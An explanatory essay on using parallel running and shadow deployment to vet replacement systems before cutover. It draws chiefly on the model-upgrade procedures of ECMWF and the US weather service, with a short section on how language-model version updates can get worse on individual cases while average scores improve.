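# Shadow deployment and parallel running as a gate for replacing trusted AI systems

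## What it means to run a replacement beside the system people rely on

Parallel running is a way of replacing a system that people depend on. The operator starts the new system while the old one is still in service, feeds both the same live inputs, and compares their outputs for some weeks or months before deciding whether to switch. Weather services change their forecast models this way. The UK Met Office's *Parallel Suite 43 release notes* call a new set of models a "parallel suite" until implementation and an "operational suite" from then on. Software companies test new versions of their services in much the same way, as do some teams that build machine-learning systems.

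The *incumbent* is the system now in service, whose output people act on. The *candidate* is the system that would replace it. A *gate* is a point the candidate may pass only with evidence and the approval of a named person or body. *Experimental and Parallel Model Runs*, a web page from the US National Weather Service's modelling centre (EMC) that was online in 2009, lists three levels of approval for a model change: the centre, its parent organisation NCEP, and the service's headquarters.

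### What a better average leaves out

People who have used a system for years know where it goes wrong. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces global forecasts for its member states, publishes lists of its models' known faults. According to the list from late 2015, the model forecast temperatures that were too low in cities, because it left out urban heat, and near coasts at night, where the error occasionally exceeded 10 °C. A coastal forecaster who knows this adds a few degrees before passing the number on. If a new model fixes the fault and nobody tells her, her correction will make the forecast too warm. ECMWF's machine-learned model has its own faults, listed in *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. Its winds around cyclones are too weak, and until a fix in July 2025 it kept forecasting rain at the same few spots, including one in the English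 Fens, even in settled weather.

An improvement can introduce new faults. In May 2015 ECMWF gave its model a new map of which grid points are land and which are sea, to represent coasts better. The source data had gaps, and a few islands disappeared, including Tahiti. The forecast for Tahiti was then for a point in the open ocean, and ECMWF scheduled the fix for early 2016. Losing the islands was a *regression*, meaning that the candidate did worse at something the incumbent did well. A few missing islands hardly change a global average score, even though the forecasts for those islands are worse.

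The best measurements of how often a replacement with a better average does worse on particular cases come from language models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 test questions fifty times each on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be explained by chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 53.0%, but while the newer model did reliably better on 17% of the problems, it did reliably worse on 6%. Across three upgrade paths and three tests, the average rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. All six upgrades would have passed a gate based only on the average. These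 percentages don't measure how often results get worse in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve. The percentages also cover only one company's models.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models as judges of search results. It found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right, and average accuracy only loosely constrains it. Suppose the incumbent answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and the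 candidate answers 85. The candidate may have gained five correct answers and lost none, for a rate of zero. It may also have gained twenty and lost fifteen, which means it gets wrong nearly a fifth of the questions the incumbent answered correctly.

The harm from a regression depends on the *downstream user*, the person or program that relies on the output. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on an instruction-following test, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when scoring required the exact format, but by 0.04 points when it allowed minor formatting errors. A program that parses the answers would therefore fail more often, though a person reading them would barely notice a difference.

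ECMWF's upgrade of 12 May 2026 (cycle 50r1) caused trouble of this kind for ECMWF itself. The new model places showers more realistically, and although it scored slightly worse on rainfall overall, ECMWF found it better on moderate to heavy rain. To achieve this, the modellers moved a share of the rain and snow, ordinarily 40%, out of the "convective" category (roughly, showers) and into another. But ecPoint, ECMWF's own program for turning model rain into rain at a point, looked up the convective share of rainfall first. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* explains that this share no longer meant the same thing, and staff had to rebuild the program's decision trees, which grew from about 400 end branches to about 1,400. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* gives a similar but milder warning that users who take the data in one file format may have to adapt to new levels and time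 steps.

### Who sees which output, and who bears the risk

For example, a coastal county might salt its roads on winter nights from twenty depots, each of which sends out its lorries if the forecast minimum is below freezing. One evening, the incumbent system forecasts a minimum of +1 °C and the candidate forecasts −2 °C. The candidate could have any of the following roles.

| Arrangement | What the candidate processes | Who acts on its output | Who pays if it is wrong |
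|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective run | Observations from past winters | Nobody | Nobody; those nights are over |
| Shadow deployment | Tonight's observations | Nobody; a computer stores the −2 °C | Nobody; drivers still face the incumbent's errors |
| Canary release | Tonight's observations | One depot | Drivers on that depot's roads |
| A/B test | Tonight's observations | Ten depots, drawn by lot | Drivers on those ten depots' roads |
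| After cutover | Tonight's observations | Every depot | Every driver in the county |
| After rollback | Nothing, or tonight's observations in shadow | Nobody | Nobody; drivers face the incumbent's errors again |

A *retrospective run* tests the candidate on archived data and can cover whole winters quickly. However, the developers may have tuned the candidate on those same winters, and archived data can lack the delays and gaps of a live night. A *parallel run* is any period in which both systems process the same live inputs. A *shadow deployment* is the strict form, in which nobody acts on the candidate's output. Weather centres often let people see that output. EMC put its parallel output online so that meteorologists in the field could comment, with a warning that these were in no way operational forecasts. In the county, the duty forecaster might see the candidate's −2 °C on a second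 screen, under a rule that decisions about the lorries use the existing system's +1 °C.

Engineers have other names for this practice. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large services, describes "traffic teeing", which means copying each live request to a second system and discarding the second reply. *Dark Launching* describes calling old and new code together and returning only one answer, and warns that people now use "dark launch" to mean different things.

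Running both systems at once tests them under the same conditions, which switching and then comparing January with February does not. Google's engineers count time among the biggest sources of change in any measurement, so a candidate that beat its predecessor's January record might only have had weather that was easier to forecast. But a longer shadow run also delays the benefits of a better system. If the candidate's forecast of −2 °C was right, people drove that night on ice it had predicted, and a county that keeps a better model in shadow for a year will have many such nights.

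In a *canary release*, some users get the candidate's real output before the rest. In Google's worked example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests, for an overall failure rate of 1%. Similarly, if the county ran a candidate at one depot in twenty and it made the wrong call on one night in five, it would get 1% of the county's decisions wrong. That 1% is easy to miss in a county-wide total, so somebody has to keep the canary depot's figures separately.

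An *A/B test* also gives real output to some users, and Google treats a canary as effectively one form of it. They differ mostly in purpose. A canary is meant to catch harm while it is small, whereas an A/B test measures an effect, here perhaps on accidents or tonnes of salt, and so needs comparable groups large enough to show one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes shadow mode as passive, because the old controller still acts, and an A/B test as active, because the new controller acts for some users. It recommends using shadow mode first for most safety-critical network systems.

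*Cutover* is the moment the candidate becomes the system in service, and *rollback* is the return to the incumbent afterwards. Google describes keeping two complete installations ready and redirecting traffic from one to the other. The operator can then roll back by redirecting traffic again, but this setup requires twice the machinery. Rollback gets harder once other things have changed to suit the new model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the model and everything it depends on as a single unit for rollback. If the county has meanwhile retuned its route-planning software to the candidate's temperatures, restoring only the old model leaves the two mismatched.

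### From observations to a forecast

A weather forecast begins with measurements. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, most from satellites, and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. These observations contain errors and leave gaps, which forecasters fill with the model's last short forecast. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives a simple example. To start the noon forecast, forecasters take the six-hour forecast made at 06 UTC, which covers the whole atmosphere, and correct it with the noon observations, allowing for the inaccuracy of both. The result is the *analysis*, the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at that time.

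The model computes the weather forward from the analysis. The *lead time* is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes, so T+24 means one day ahead and T+360 means fifteen. Small differences at the start can grow into entirely different weather several days later, so ECMWF runs an *ensemble* of 51 forecasts at once, as its *Data assimilation* explains. One starts from the best initial state, and the other fifty use slightly altered starting conditions and a slightly altered model. If 40 of the 51 forecasts show frost in the county on Thursday, frost is likely, but if the forecasts differ widely, Thursday's weather is uncertain.

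### Why weather suits the method

Both models can work from the same inputs, because satellites and weather stations report the same measurements whichever model is in service. Many other systems lack this property. Google's chapter points out that a canary's reply to one request can change the same client's next request, which may then go to the old version. The two weather models share observations but need not share the analysis. EMC's parallel runs included the candidate's full cycle of short forecast and correction, because changes and errors can grow as the cycle repeats. A candidate that is slightly too dry makes a six-hour forecast that is too dry, which pulls its next analysis towards dryness, and the next forecast starts from that analysis. If the testers had given it the incumbent's analysis every six hours, they would have removed the error each time before it could build up.

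The forecast also doesn't affect the weather. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasts differ from forecasts of natural events in this respect. An authoritative economic forecast changes what people do, and so changes the economy. A traffic forecast can make itself wrong in the same way, when a service predicts that a road will be empty and drivers all turn onto it.

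The usual theory of scoring forecasts assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out what follows without it. They call a forecast F correct if it equals P(Y | do(F)), the distribution of the outcome Y once the forecaster has issued F. For weather, this is P(Y) whatever anyone forecasts. But suppose that officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of an epidemic wave exceeds one half, that distancing always prevents the wave, and that without it the wave always comes. A forecast above one half then makes the probability of a wave 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is correct.

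The salting county's shadow run could easily go wrong if it scored the two models on whether ice formed on the roads. If the incumbent forecasts ice and the candidate does not, the lorries go out and no ice forms. The candidate then looks right because the county acted on the incumbent's forecast. Scoring the models on air temperature avoids this, since salting the roads does not warm the air. So the condition holds for weather partly because meteorologists score forecasts against the weather, not its consequences.

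Finally, forecasts can be checked quickly. The county knows by morning what the overnight minimum was. ECMWF announced on 20 February 2026 that cycle 50r1 had entered its release candidate phase, and even a fifteen-day forecast made that day could be checked by 7 March, before the switch on 12 May. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run that took much longer to check. In September 2022, researchers had a model list 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process went on deciding who got rental assistance. They needed a year to learn that 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Twelve people on the list had received assistance in the meantime, which may have kept some of them out of that count.

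How much of the weather services' gate can carry over to an AI system depends on which of these conditions the system meets. A chat assistant, a clinical risk score and an agent that edits a company's files may each meet different ones. The clinical score, for example, often exists to prevent the event it predicts, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes of medical predictions.

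## How weather services came to test new models in parallel

Weather services were issuing computer forecasts before they had a procedure for approving new models. Sweden produced the first operational computer forecast in September 1954. A joint unit of the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy followed on 6 May 1955, and the UK on 2 November 1965, according to the Met Office's *History of numerical weather prediction*. The US unit began with the most sophisticated model of the time, which divided the atmosphere into three levels. *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018), an insiders' history, reports that forecasters found this model of very limited use and that a two-level replacement failed too. The unit then fell back on a single-level model, which also failed at first but was simple enough for the staff to work out what was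 wrong. By 1958 it was improving forecasts. The results were also slow to arrive, reaching forecasters some twelve hours after the observations, because collecting the data, punching it onto cards and checking it by hand took about ten hours.

Much of the evidence for this history is retrospective. *The decade the forecast got good* (2026), a blog history, quotes Fred Shuman, the unit's first employee, who wrote in 1989 that the early models had "very serious defects". Lynch (2008) reran the first computer forecasts, from 1950, starting from a modern reconstruction of that year's weather. His reruns show what the method can do with a starting point that forecasters in 1950 did not have.

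### Scoring computers against forecasters

At the time, the US unit measured the errors of its single-level and three-level forecasts and compared them with the errors of the incumbent method, charts drawn by human forecasters at the National Weather Analysis Center. It also broke the results down by forecast length, height, data coverage and distance from the edge of the model's map.

A way of scoring people already existed. The S1 score dates from 1947, and its purpose was to rate the service's own forecasters. Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*, gives the formula:

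S1 = 100 × Σ|error in the forecast gradient| ÷ Σ(observed or forecast gradient, whichever is greater)

The gradient here is the change in pressure from one point to the next, which largely determines the wind. Suppose the pressure rises by 8 hPa between two points and the forecast rise was 6 hPa. The error of 2 is 25% of the larger gradient, so this pair alone scores 25. A perfect forecast scores zero, but so does a forecast with every pressure 5 hPa too low, because all its differences are right.

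The forecasters' sea-level charts averaged 65.3 in 1948 and 63.7 in 1960, where a lower score is better. Their charts for the 500 hPa level, roughly five and a half kilometres up, improved from 53.6 in 1955 to 45.2 in 1959, around the time the computer forecasts became useful. Sea-level scores for both the forecasters and the model are available from July 1966 to February 1975. Hirano puts these on a scale where 0 is the forecasters' average before that period and 100 is perfect. On this scale, the forecasters scored between 15 and 18, depending on the season, and the model between 7 and 11.

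That comparison gave the forecasters an advantage. They could see the model's output and correct it, and their forecasts covered 30 hours where the model's covered 36. Hirano (1992), in *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record*, explains that the 30 hours ran from the latest surface analysis. A proper parallel run would have given the forecasters and the model the same inputs. The comparisons continued anyway, and Hughes (1990), in *Skill of Medium Range Forecasts*, still plotted "man and machine" side by side, with an update due every February.

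### Why older models stayed in service

The US service often kept an old model running after it had a better one. In 1971 it introduced the Limited-area Fine-mesh Model (LFM), which covered the region around North America and was designed to run about two hours after observation time. Developers made their last major change to it in 1981. In March 1985 the service added the Nested Grid Model (NGM), which beat the LFM at sea level by about six points on the S1 score, where lower is better. Yet the record of LFM scores continues to December 1993. The LFM averaged 47.1 that year, against 34.4 for the global model.

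Hirano explains that the LFM gave forecasters their first guidance after each observation time. Forecasters with a deadline could not wait for a better model to finish running, so a mediocre forecast that had already arrived was more useful. White and colleagues describe the same pressure on the global model. After a faster computer made its forecasts available earlier, forecasters did not want a model that needed more computation to delay them again. The developers therefore arranged to use less than the computer's full capacity so that delivery times would stay the same. The line of regional models continued with the Eta model and then the NAM, which the service retired in 2026.

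Weather services sometimes also kept an old model running to give users time to adapt. When a new seasonal forecasting system went into service in March 2011, the old one ran until late September 2012 for this reason. These cases were not shadow deployments, since people could act on the output of both models, but they show that a candidate can be more accurate than the incumbent without replacing everything the incumbent does.

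### Parallel tests and the failure of 1998

By 1985 the US centre was testing an upgrade to its global model in parallel, running a version with new physics beside the operational one and comparing their scores, weather maps and systematic errors. The main score was the *anomaly correlation*, which measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the real one. Meteorologists treat 0.6 as the lowest score for a useful forecast. In February and March 1985, the new version's forecasts stayed above 0.6 for five days over the northern mid-latitudes, a day longer than the old version's. The new version went into service on 17 April.

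The headline score did not always determine whether a change was adopted. In 1991, five months of parallel tests showed almost no difference in skill near the surface or at 500 hPa outside the tropics, but forecasters found the finer-resolution candidate much more useful, especially for heavy rain. In 1993, the centre adopted a new treatment of convection that had improved forecasts of tropical storms and of most US rainfall, although it made the five-day 500 hPa score worse, usually by one or two percentage points.

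Long parallel tests could still miss a slow fault. In January 1995 the centre began feeding the model satellite estimates of moisture over the oceans. In the tropical North Pacific these were 10% higher than the model's own values, and the model rained out the excess in the first two days of each forecast. This changed the tropical circulation and reduced rain over the continents, which dried the soil. In October 1995, after nine months of parallel testing, the centre introduced an upgrade that removed a correction that had been pulling soil moisture back towards normal. The soil then drifted to extreme values, and the centre did not fix this until February 1997.

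The worst case came on 15 June 1998, in an upgrade that White and colleagues call "The Implementation from Hell". By then the centre had become NCEP, and its modelling branch had become EMC. The upgrade refined the grid from about 105 km to 80 km, raised the number of levels from 28 to 42, and changed the physics and the data assimilation, all at once. Forecasts then got worse, according to both the statistics and the forecasters. EMC made corrections in June and July, but it could not test further ones at full resolution on its computers. On 5 October, after a shortened test, it went back to the coarser grid but kept nearly all of the new physics.

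The new model's winds had scored better than the old model's against its own analyses, but worse against observations. An analysis can share the errors of the short forecast used to produce it, so scoring a model against its own analyses can miss those errors. White and colleagues write that EMC learned from the episode to include the fit to observations in its evaluations, and that it made later upgrades more rigorous.

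### The parallel slots of the 2000s

From 1999 to 2007, EMC kept a log of its global parallel runs, with nearly thirty entries. Each entry gives the experiment's name, the computer slot it ran in (such as PRX or PRY), the control EMC compared it with, the start and end dates, and the implementation date, if there was one. The control was usually the operational global model, first called MRF and later GFS.

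| Experiment | Control | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the finer 1998 grid | MRF | 30 June 1999 to 24 January 2000 | In service 24 January 2000 |
| June 2000 package | MRF | 16 March to 1 June 2000 | One part, the repositioning of tropical storms, in service 5 July; the rest dropped for "mixed results" |
| Satellite winds over the sea | MRF | 19 June to 10 July 2001 | Needed more work on data selection; a revised version in service January 2002 |
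| Shortened version of a new high-resolution model | PRX, another candidate | 8 October to 3 December 2001 | Merged into the main test |
| Mountain blocking (air flowing around mountains) | GFS | 20 November 2003 to 25 February 2004 | In service 24 February 2004 |

Most of the runs that led to an upgrade lasted between three and seven months, and several continued until a day or two after the switch. Using another candidate as the control let EMC see the effect of a single change within a larger package. The log also shows that some candidates failed in whole or in part, which is some evidence that the tests influenced decisions. But it has no column for the standard a candidate had to meet or for who decided whether it met that standard.

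Forecasters also helped evaluate new models. Before the October 2002 upgrade, five NCEP centres and the laboratory that makes statistical corrections assessed the candidate. Aviation forecasters found better one-day forecasts of cloud and icing, and marine forecasters preferred its forecasts of deeper storms. The hurricane centre found larger errors in Atlantic storm tracks beyond three days, though in a small sample, and the South American desk found "bombs" of false heavy rain. EMC went ahead with the upgrade, but in 2008 it cancelled another one after the statistics showed little difference and two centres reported worse forecasts.

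An undated EMC slide, *Transition Steps (Modeling)*, lists the steps a change was meant to go through. Developers start with case studies and low-resolution runs that take little computing. They then connect the model to the full cycle of forecast and correction, still at low resolution, and run it for all seasons to find errors that build up. The full-resolution parallel run starts only after these tests. It runs in real time, and forecasters evaluate it.

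### Two branches, two ideas of testing

NCEP (2011) published the findings of an external review along with its own planned responses. The review used figures up to mid-2009 and looked at EMC, which develops the models, and NCEP Central Operations, which runs them. Both branches supported rigorous testing before a change but disagreed on how to do it.

Operations aimed to deliver 99% of products within 15 minutes of the expected time, and had regularly done so since September 2006. Every model change put that record at risk, but EMC's job was to improve the forecasts, which meant changing the models. The reviewers found that operations had introduced some new procedures on its own, faster than the researchers could adapt. They described relations between the two leaderships as seriously strained, and one executive said too much time went on "fighting". The two branches also seemed to compete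 over who approved changes. Staff lower down got upgrades through by making ad hoc arrangements.

The reviewers recommended a joint, written process to establish that a change was scientifically and computationally sound. It would set out why the change was needed, how it would affect other systems, and what benefit to expect. NCEP promised a significant overhaul and in January 2011 listed it as started.

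They also endorsed a plan to test the whole suite of models together on the backup supercomputer, because a seemingly harmless change to the global analysis could alter the global forecast and then the forecast from the hurricane model that starts from it. NCEP tried this with its July 2010 upgrade. A change in May 2011 showed that upgrades could also disrupt the statistical corrections applied to the models' output. EMC changed the treatment of the land surface, which strengthened low-level winds. Because this counted as a minor upgrade, the statistics laboratory did not recalculate its corrections, which were still adding speed to make up for winds that had been too weak. This caused a run of false alarms for high winds until the laboratory recalculated the corrections.

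### The longer evaluation of 2016

In 2012 EMC set up a Model Evaluation Group to review forecasts every week, partly to reduce surprises after upgrades. EMC tested the next big upgrade, in January 2015, for 32 months and four hurricane seasons, but it still brought a new fault. New soil moisture data reduced the model's excessive drizzle but made its summer forecasts for the Great Plains too hot and dry. The developers had a partial remedy but could not test it in time to include it. Dorian, Ek and colleagues report many complaints from field offices that summer in *Reducing systematic errors in GFS sensible weather forecasts*.

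EMC changed the procedure for the next upgrade, which went into service on 11 May 2016. Until then the official evaluation had centred on a 30-day parallel run by the operations branch. According to the briefing for EMC's decision, *GDAS/GFS V13.0.0 Upgrades for 2016* (Tallapragada, 2016), those 30 days were now only for checking the computing. The scientific evaluation came earlier and used 34 months of retrospective and real-time forecasts, plus a separate rerun of Hurricane Sandy. Field offices took part and proposed cases from their own regions, so an office that had complained about hot, dry summers could see how the candidate handled them. The 34 months included several summers and winters, which a 30-day run could not, though most of the forecasts were reruns of past periods.

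The same briefing includes a scorecard of anomaly correlations, errors and biases for the whole period, so EMC was using scorecards by March 2016. Dorian and colleagues sum up the change in outlook as "Not just 500 hPa height anymore". They add that people now used and scrutinised the model's forecasts of everyday weather near the ground. A single score for the flow at 500 hPa, five and a half kilometres up, was of little use to those people.

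A single score could also improve when a change made forecasts worse in other ways. In July 2010 EMC increased the mixing of momentum throughout the model to reduce wind errors. The average error fell substantially, but winds became slightly too weak, and forecasters in the Caribbean complained that the model had lost its realistic bursts of trade wind, which matter to aviation. Weakening the wind can improve an error score because a strong wind in slightly the wrong place is counted as an error twice, once where it was forecast and once where it blew. A table that lists bias beside error makes this problem easier to spot.

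Comparisons between countries also needed common measures. The World Meteorological Organization's Commission for Basic Systems established a standard verification system for long-range forecasts. Agreeing on scores is fairly straightforward for large-scale model output but harder for local forecasts, because national offices work in different ways. White and colleagues compare five centres' global models over two decades and find that skill often rises or falls at several centres at once, which suggests that some periods are easier to forecast.

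The results of the 2016 scorecard and the checks beside it were mixed. The five-day 500 hPa correlation rose by 0.004 in the northern hemisphere and 0.007 in the southern, both statistically significant. Forecasts of moderate rain over the United States improved, but forecasts of whether it would rain at all got worse, as did temperature forecasts for the upper stratosphere. Of nine cases from the field offices, EMC judged the candidate better in six and the incumbent better in three. The hurricane centre found that storm forecasts improved but declined to endorse the upgrade, because tests of the hurricane models that depend on it were incomplete.

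## The stages from frozen candidate to final approval

In January 2011, after the external review, NCEP formed a small team of developers and operators to improve how it replaced models. Their work led to a written procedure, now in its second version, the *Environmental Equivalence 2 (EE2) Consolidated Document* (2018). "Environmental equivalence" means that developers test on a computing set-up that matches the operational one, so that a model that works for them also works for the operators. EE2 covers every model in the operational suite, and NCEP still lists it as the document that governs upgrades.

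### From the charter to the science briefing

An upgrade starts with a charter, which the lead developer writes 6 to 18 months before the planned switch. The charter sets out the changes and their expected benefits, the risks, the test plan and the funding. Because the test plan comes before the results, the developers can't easily pick only the tests the candidate did well on. At a quarterly briefing, the directors of NCEP and of its operations branch, NCEP Central Operations, then see a one-page summary with the schedule, risks and resources each marked green, yellow or red.

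Six months ahead, developers and operators hold a kick-off meeting. The developers report how much computing time and disk space the candidate needs and which output files will change. If it needs at least three times the incumbent's computing power, a separate committee must approve it. The operators bring a list of the incumbent's unresolved faults. Before handing over the new code, the developers must fix each fault or record why they could not. Around the same time, the National Weather Service publishes the plan, and users have 30 days to comment.

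The developers then freeze a final version of the model, because any later improvement would make some of the test results out of date. The science evaluation of the frozen version lasts at least 30 days, and considerably longer for a change as large as replacing the core of the global model. Ideally it includes both live forecasts and reruns of past ones. Before it begins, the developers write to possible evaluators inside and outside the Weather Service, describing the changes and their expected effect on forecasts. The evaluators can then check whether the expected improvements appear.

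If there isn't enough computing power to rerun several full seasons, evaluators can ask for reruns of particular cases, though these can mislead. A forecaster might ask for the storms that the incumbent missed. A candidate that predicts too many storms will look good on those dates, because its false alarms fall on other dates. Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018) warn against this in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the Integrated Forecasting System* and write that a test of extreme weather should score all cases, including those in which nothing extreme happened.

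Two directors must next approve the candidate's science. The lead developer presents the results to a change control board, where the director of the developing organisation (EMC, for example) decides whether to proceed. The NCEP director then holds a science briefing, where the evaluators discuss their findings. The developers hand over the code only if both directors approve. An upgrade that changes no results can skip the science review if the NCEP director agrees in writing.

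Under the first version of the procedure, the operators collected the evaluators' verdicts at the end of their own 30-day run. Under EE2, the evaluators give their scientific verdict before the hand-off, as happened with EMC's 2016 upgrade. The operators therefore don't spend weeks installing a model that forecasters then reject.

### From the hand-off to the technical briefing

Central Operations receives the code about thirteen weeks before the switch and repeats the developers' technical tests. Its analysts run the same job twice and check that the two outputs match bit for bit. They also run the job on half and double the planned number of processors, and try awkward cases such as a hurricane that crosses the International Date Line or a false report of a tropical storm in winter.

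Other tests check how the program handles missing input. If an essential file is missing, the program must stop and report the reason. If the forecast can continue without the file, the program must log a warning. Any job that takes more than 15 minutes must be able to resume where it stopped after a crash. When the analysts find serious deficiencies, they send the candidate back with a list of what to fix.

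Once the candidate is running in parallel, a data team compares its files with the incumbent's and looks for changes that the draft public notice does not mention. The developers must then correct either the notice or the model. Users can try the new files too. *Communicating NCEP Model Upgrades* (Klemmer, 2018) describes a separate public server for parallel data, which keeps people from mistaking the data for the operational forecast. The formal notice goes out around five weeks before the switch.

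If the candidate delivers its products more than five minutes later than the incumbent, the NCEP director has to approve the delay. Developers and operators check delivery times at the science briefings, during the technical tests and again in the final run, because developers work on crowded machines, where running times vary, and can often give only a rough estimate. The rule stops developers from making forecasters wait longer without anyone senior noticing, though a slower model can still be approved. This was a real danger in a service whose forecasters had kept using the LFM because it arrived first.

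Five weeks before the switch, Central Operations starts a 30-day stability test, with the candidate set up exactly as it would run in service. If the code crashes, a bug appears or a downstream system has trouble, the developer or an analyst fixes the problem and the 30 days start again, so the version that goes into service has run for 30 days in a row without a known problem.

Thirty days without a fault are good evidence against common faults but weak evidence against rare ones. A fault that occurs at random on one day in ten has only a 4% chance of not appearing in thirty days. For a fault that occurs on one day in a hundred, the chance is 74%.

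After the test, Central Operations gives the NCEP director a technical briefing. If the director approves, the switch follows about a week later. According to Klemmer, the operators' share of the work takes up to 15 weeks per upgrade, and 25 models are upgraded in an average year. If every upgrade took the full 15 weeks, about seven would be under way at any time.

Many of these models depend on each other, so EE2 also covers downstream systems. The developers must contact the team responsible for each one and provide parallel data as early as possible. Each team should test its own system from end to end, preferably one or two months before the hand-off. If a team makes only the changes its system needs to keep working, these go into service with the main upgrade and skip the full procedure. If it adds improvements of its own, it normally has to go through all the stages. For a major upgrade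 to a model that many others use, such as the global model, Central Operations tests the whole production suite together. The weak point is the list of dependants, because developers find it harder to document who uses their output than whose output they use. NCEP acknowledges this and asks only for a good-faith estimate.

### Why the developers don't run the last test

People who have worked on a model for years can overlook some of the software it depends on. EE2 gives the example of a developer whose account loads a particular software package at every login. If the release notes don't mention the package, the model works for the developer but fails for the operators, whose machine loads a different version. A colleague with the same login setup might never notice the omission, but the operators find it because they build the model from the written instructions.

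The operators, who answer for on-time delivery, also have less reason than the developers to excuse a crash as a one-off.

The separation has caused several problems at NCEP. The first version of the procedure called for both branches to share one code repository. For security reasons they got two, and staff began exchanging small changes outside both, so developers could start the next upgrade from code that lacked fixes made in operations. EE2 requires the operators to return every significant change and the developers to merge it, though it still lists mismatched code as a potential problem. The branches also had to communicate better. NCEP's action plan of January 2012 had their leaders meet at least weekly and called for a final authority wherever their responsibilities overlapped.

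### The emergency route

Some changes can't wait six months. Central Operations calls these "accelerated implementations" and allows them on three grounds:

- an operational system has failed;
- incoming data is about to change in a way that would break or degrade the forecast;
- senior management orders a change, such as the use of a new instrument, as soon as possible.

After a failure, the operators first rerun the job. If it stops again at the same point and they can't get it to finish, they call the developer or a named backup, one of whom must be reachable in the evening and on holidays. The developer supplies a repair or a workaround so the forecast can finish. The operators keep the files from the failed run to help the developer find a permanent fix. In the other two situations, the developer delivers the changed code with a written explanation of why it is needed, and drafts a notice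 if users need a warning.

The first two grounds refer to events that others can check. The third depends on a manager's judgement, and a manager in a hurry could use it to avoid the tests.

Smaller repairs also bypass the change control board. They can be identified by their NCEP version numbers, because any version the board has formally evaluated must end in zero. In March 2017 NCEP put version 4.0.0 of the NAM, its regional model, into service. Soon afterwards a forecaster noticed that the wind direction was wrong in one of the output grids, a fault that the developer and the tests had missed. The repaired model became version 4.0.1.

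According to *The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), ECMWF staff can also repair a severe error outside the normal cycle if a quick solution exists. They first run the repaired version alongside the existing one on a number of cases and compare the results. If they are mixed, the repair waits for the next upgrade or a later one.

### ECMWF's three phases

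ECMWF calls each new version of its forecasting system a cycle, and a cycle usually takes 9 to 12 months to pass through the alpha, beta and release candidate phases. ECMWF doesn't have enough computing time to run full-resolution tests on every idea, so it starts with smaller tests and runs the larger ones only on ideas that pass. A test of the single high-resolution forecast on a coarser grid uses about 7% of the computing time of its operational equivalent. The same test at full resolution uses 58%, and a full-resolution test of the 51-member ensemble uses 92%.

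In the alpha phase, researchers test their changes, of which there may be a hundred, one at a time against a standard control run for the most recent summer and winter. Teams combine related changes into ten or fewer packages, and staff then build the new cycle step by step, testing each step. They run the whole system at full resolution only after that, for about two months. Buizza and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if a fault appears only at full resolution, staff have to trace it through roughly a hundred changes they have already merged.

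ECMWF planned to launch Cycle 43r3 on 14 April 2017, but full-scale research tests in December 2016 and January 2017 revealed problems in changes that staff had already merged. Staff revised some of those changes and launched the cycle on 11 July. Buizza and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the process was working, but they also recommended more testing at an earlier stage, since the tests that used less computing had missed the problems.

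In the beta phase, the candidate cycle moves from the Research Department, which developed it, to the Forecast Department, which will run it. The Forecast Department's version must first reproduce the research version's results bit for bit, because any difference would point to a mistake in the hand-over and not to the science. The candidate then runs alongside the operational system. A team independent of the developers evaluates it, and the analysts who write a daily report on the operational forecasts note where the two systems differ. Staff can still make a few changes that alter the results, provided they document them.

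In the release candidate phase, the system is final and developers can no longer change it. It runs at or close to real time, and users receive all its data. The phase lasts one month for an ordinary upgrade and three months for a major one, such as a finer grid. This is stricter than the US rule, which lets a developer repair the model during the last run and restart the 30 days.

A working group from both departments manages the process and advises ECMWF's Directorate, which decides whether to launch the new cycle. A cycle can qualify by improving the forecasts, representing the Earth more realistically or adding useful products. The Directorate can therefore accept a cycle that leaves the scores unchanged but helps make later improvements possible.

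The most recent upgrade spent longer in these phases than the 2018 account suggests. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) gives the timetable. ECMWF declared cycle 50r1 ready for implementation in September 2025, which ended the alpha phase. The beta phase then took about five months instead of two. ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2025) had announced the release candidate phase for late January 2026, but it began on 19 February. The launch slipped from April to 12 May, which gave users almost twelve weeks with the final version.

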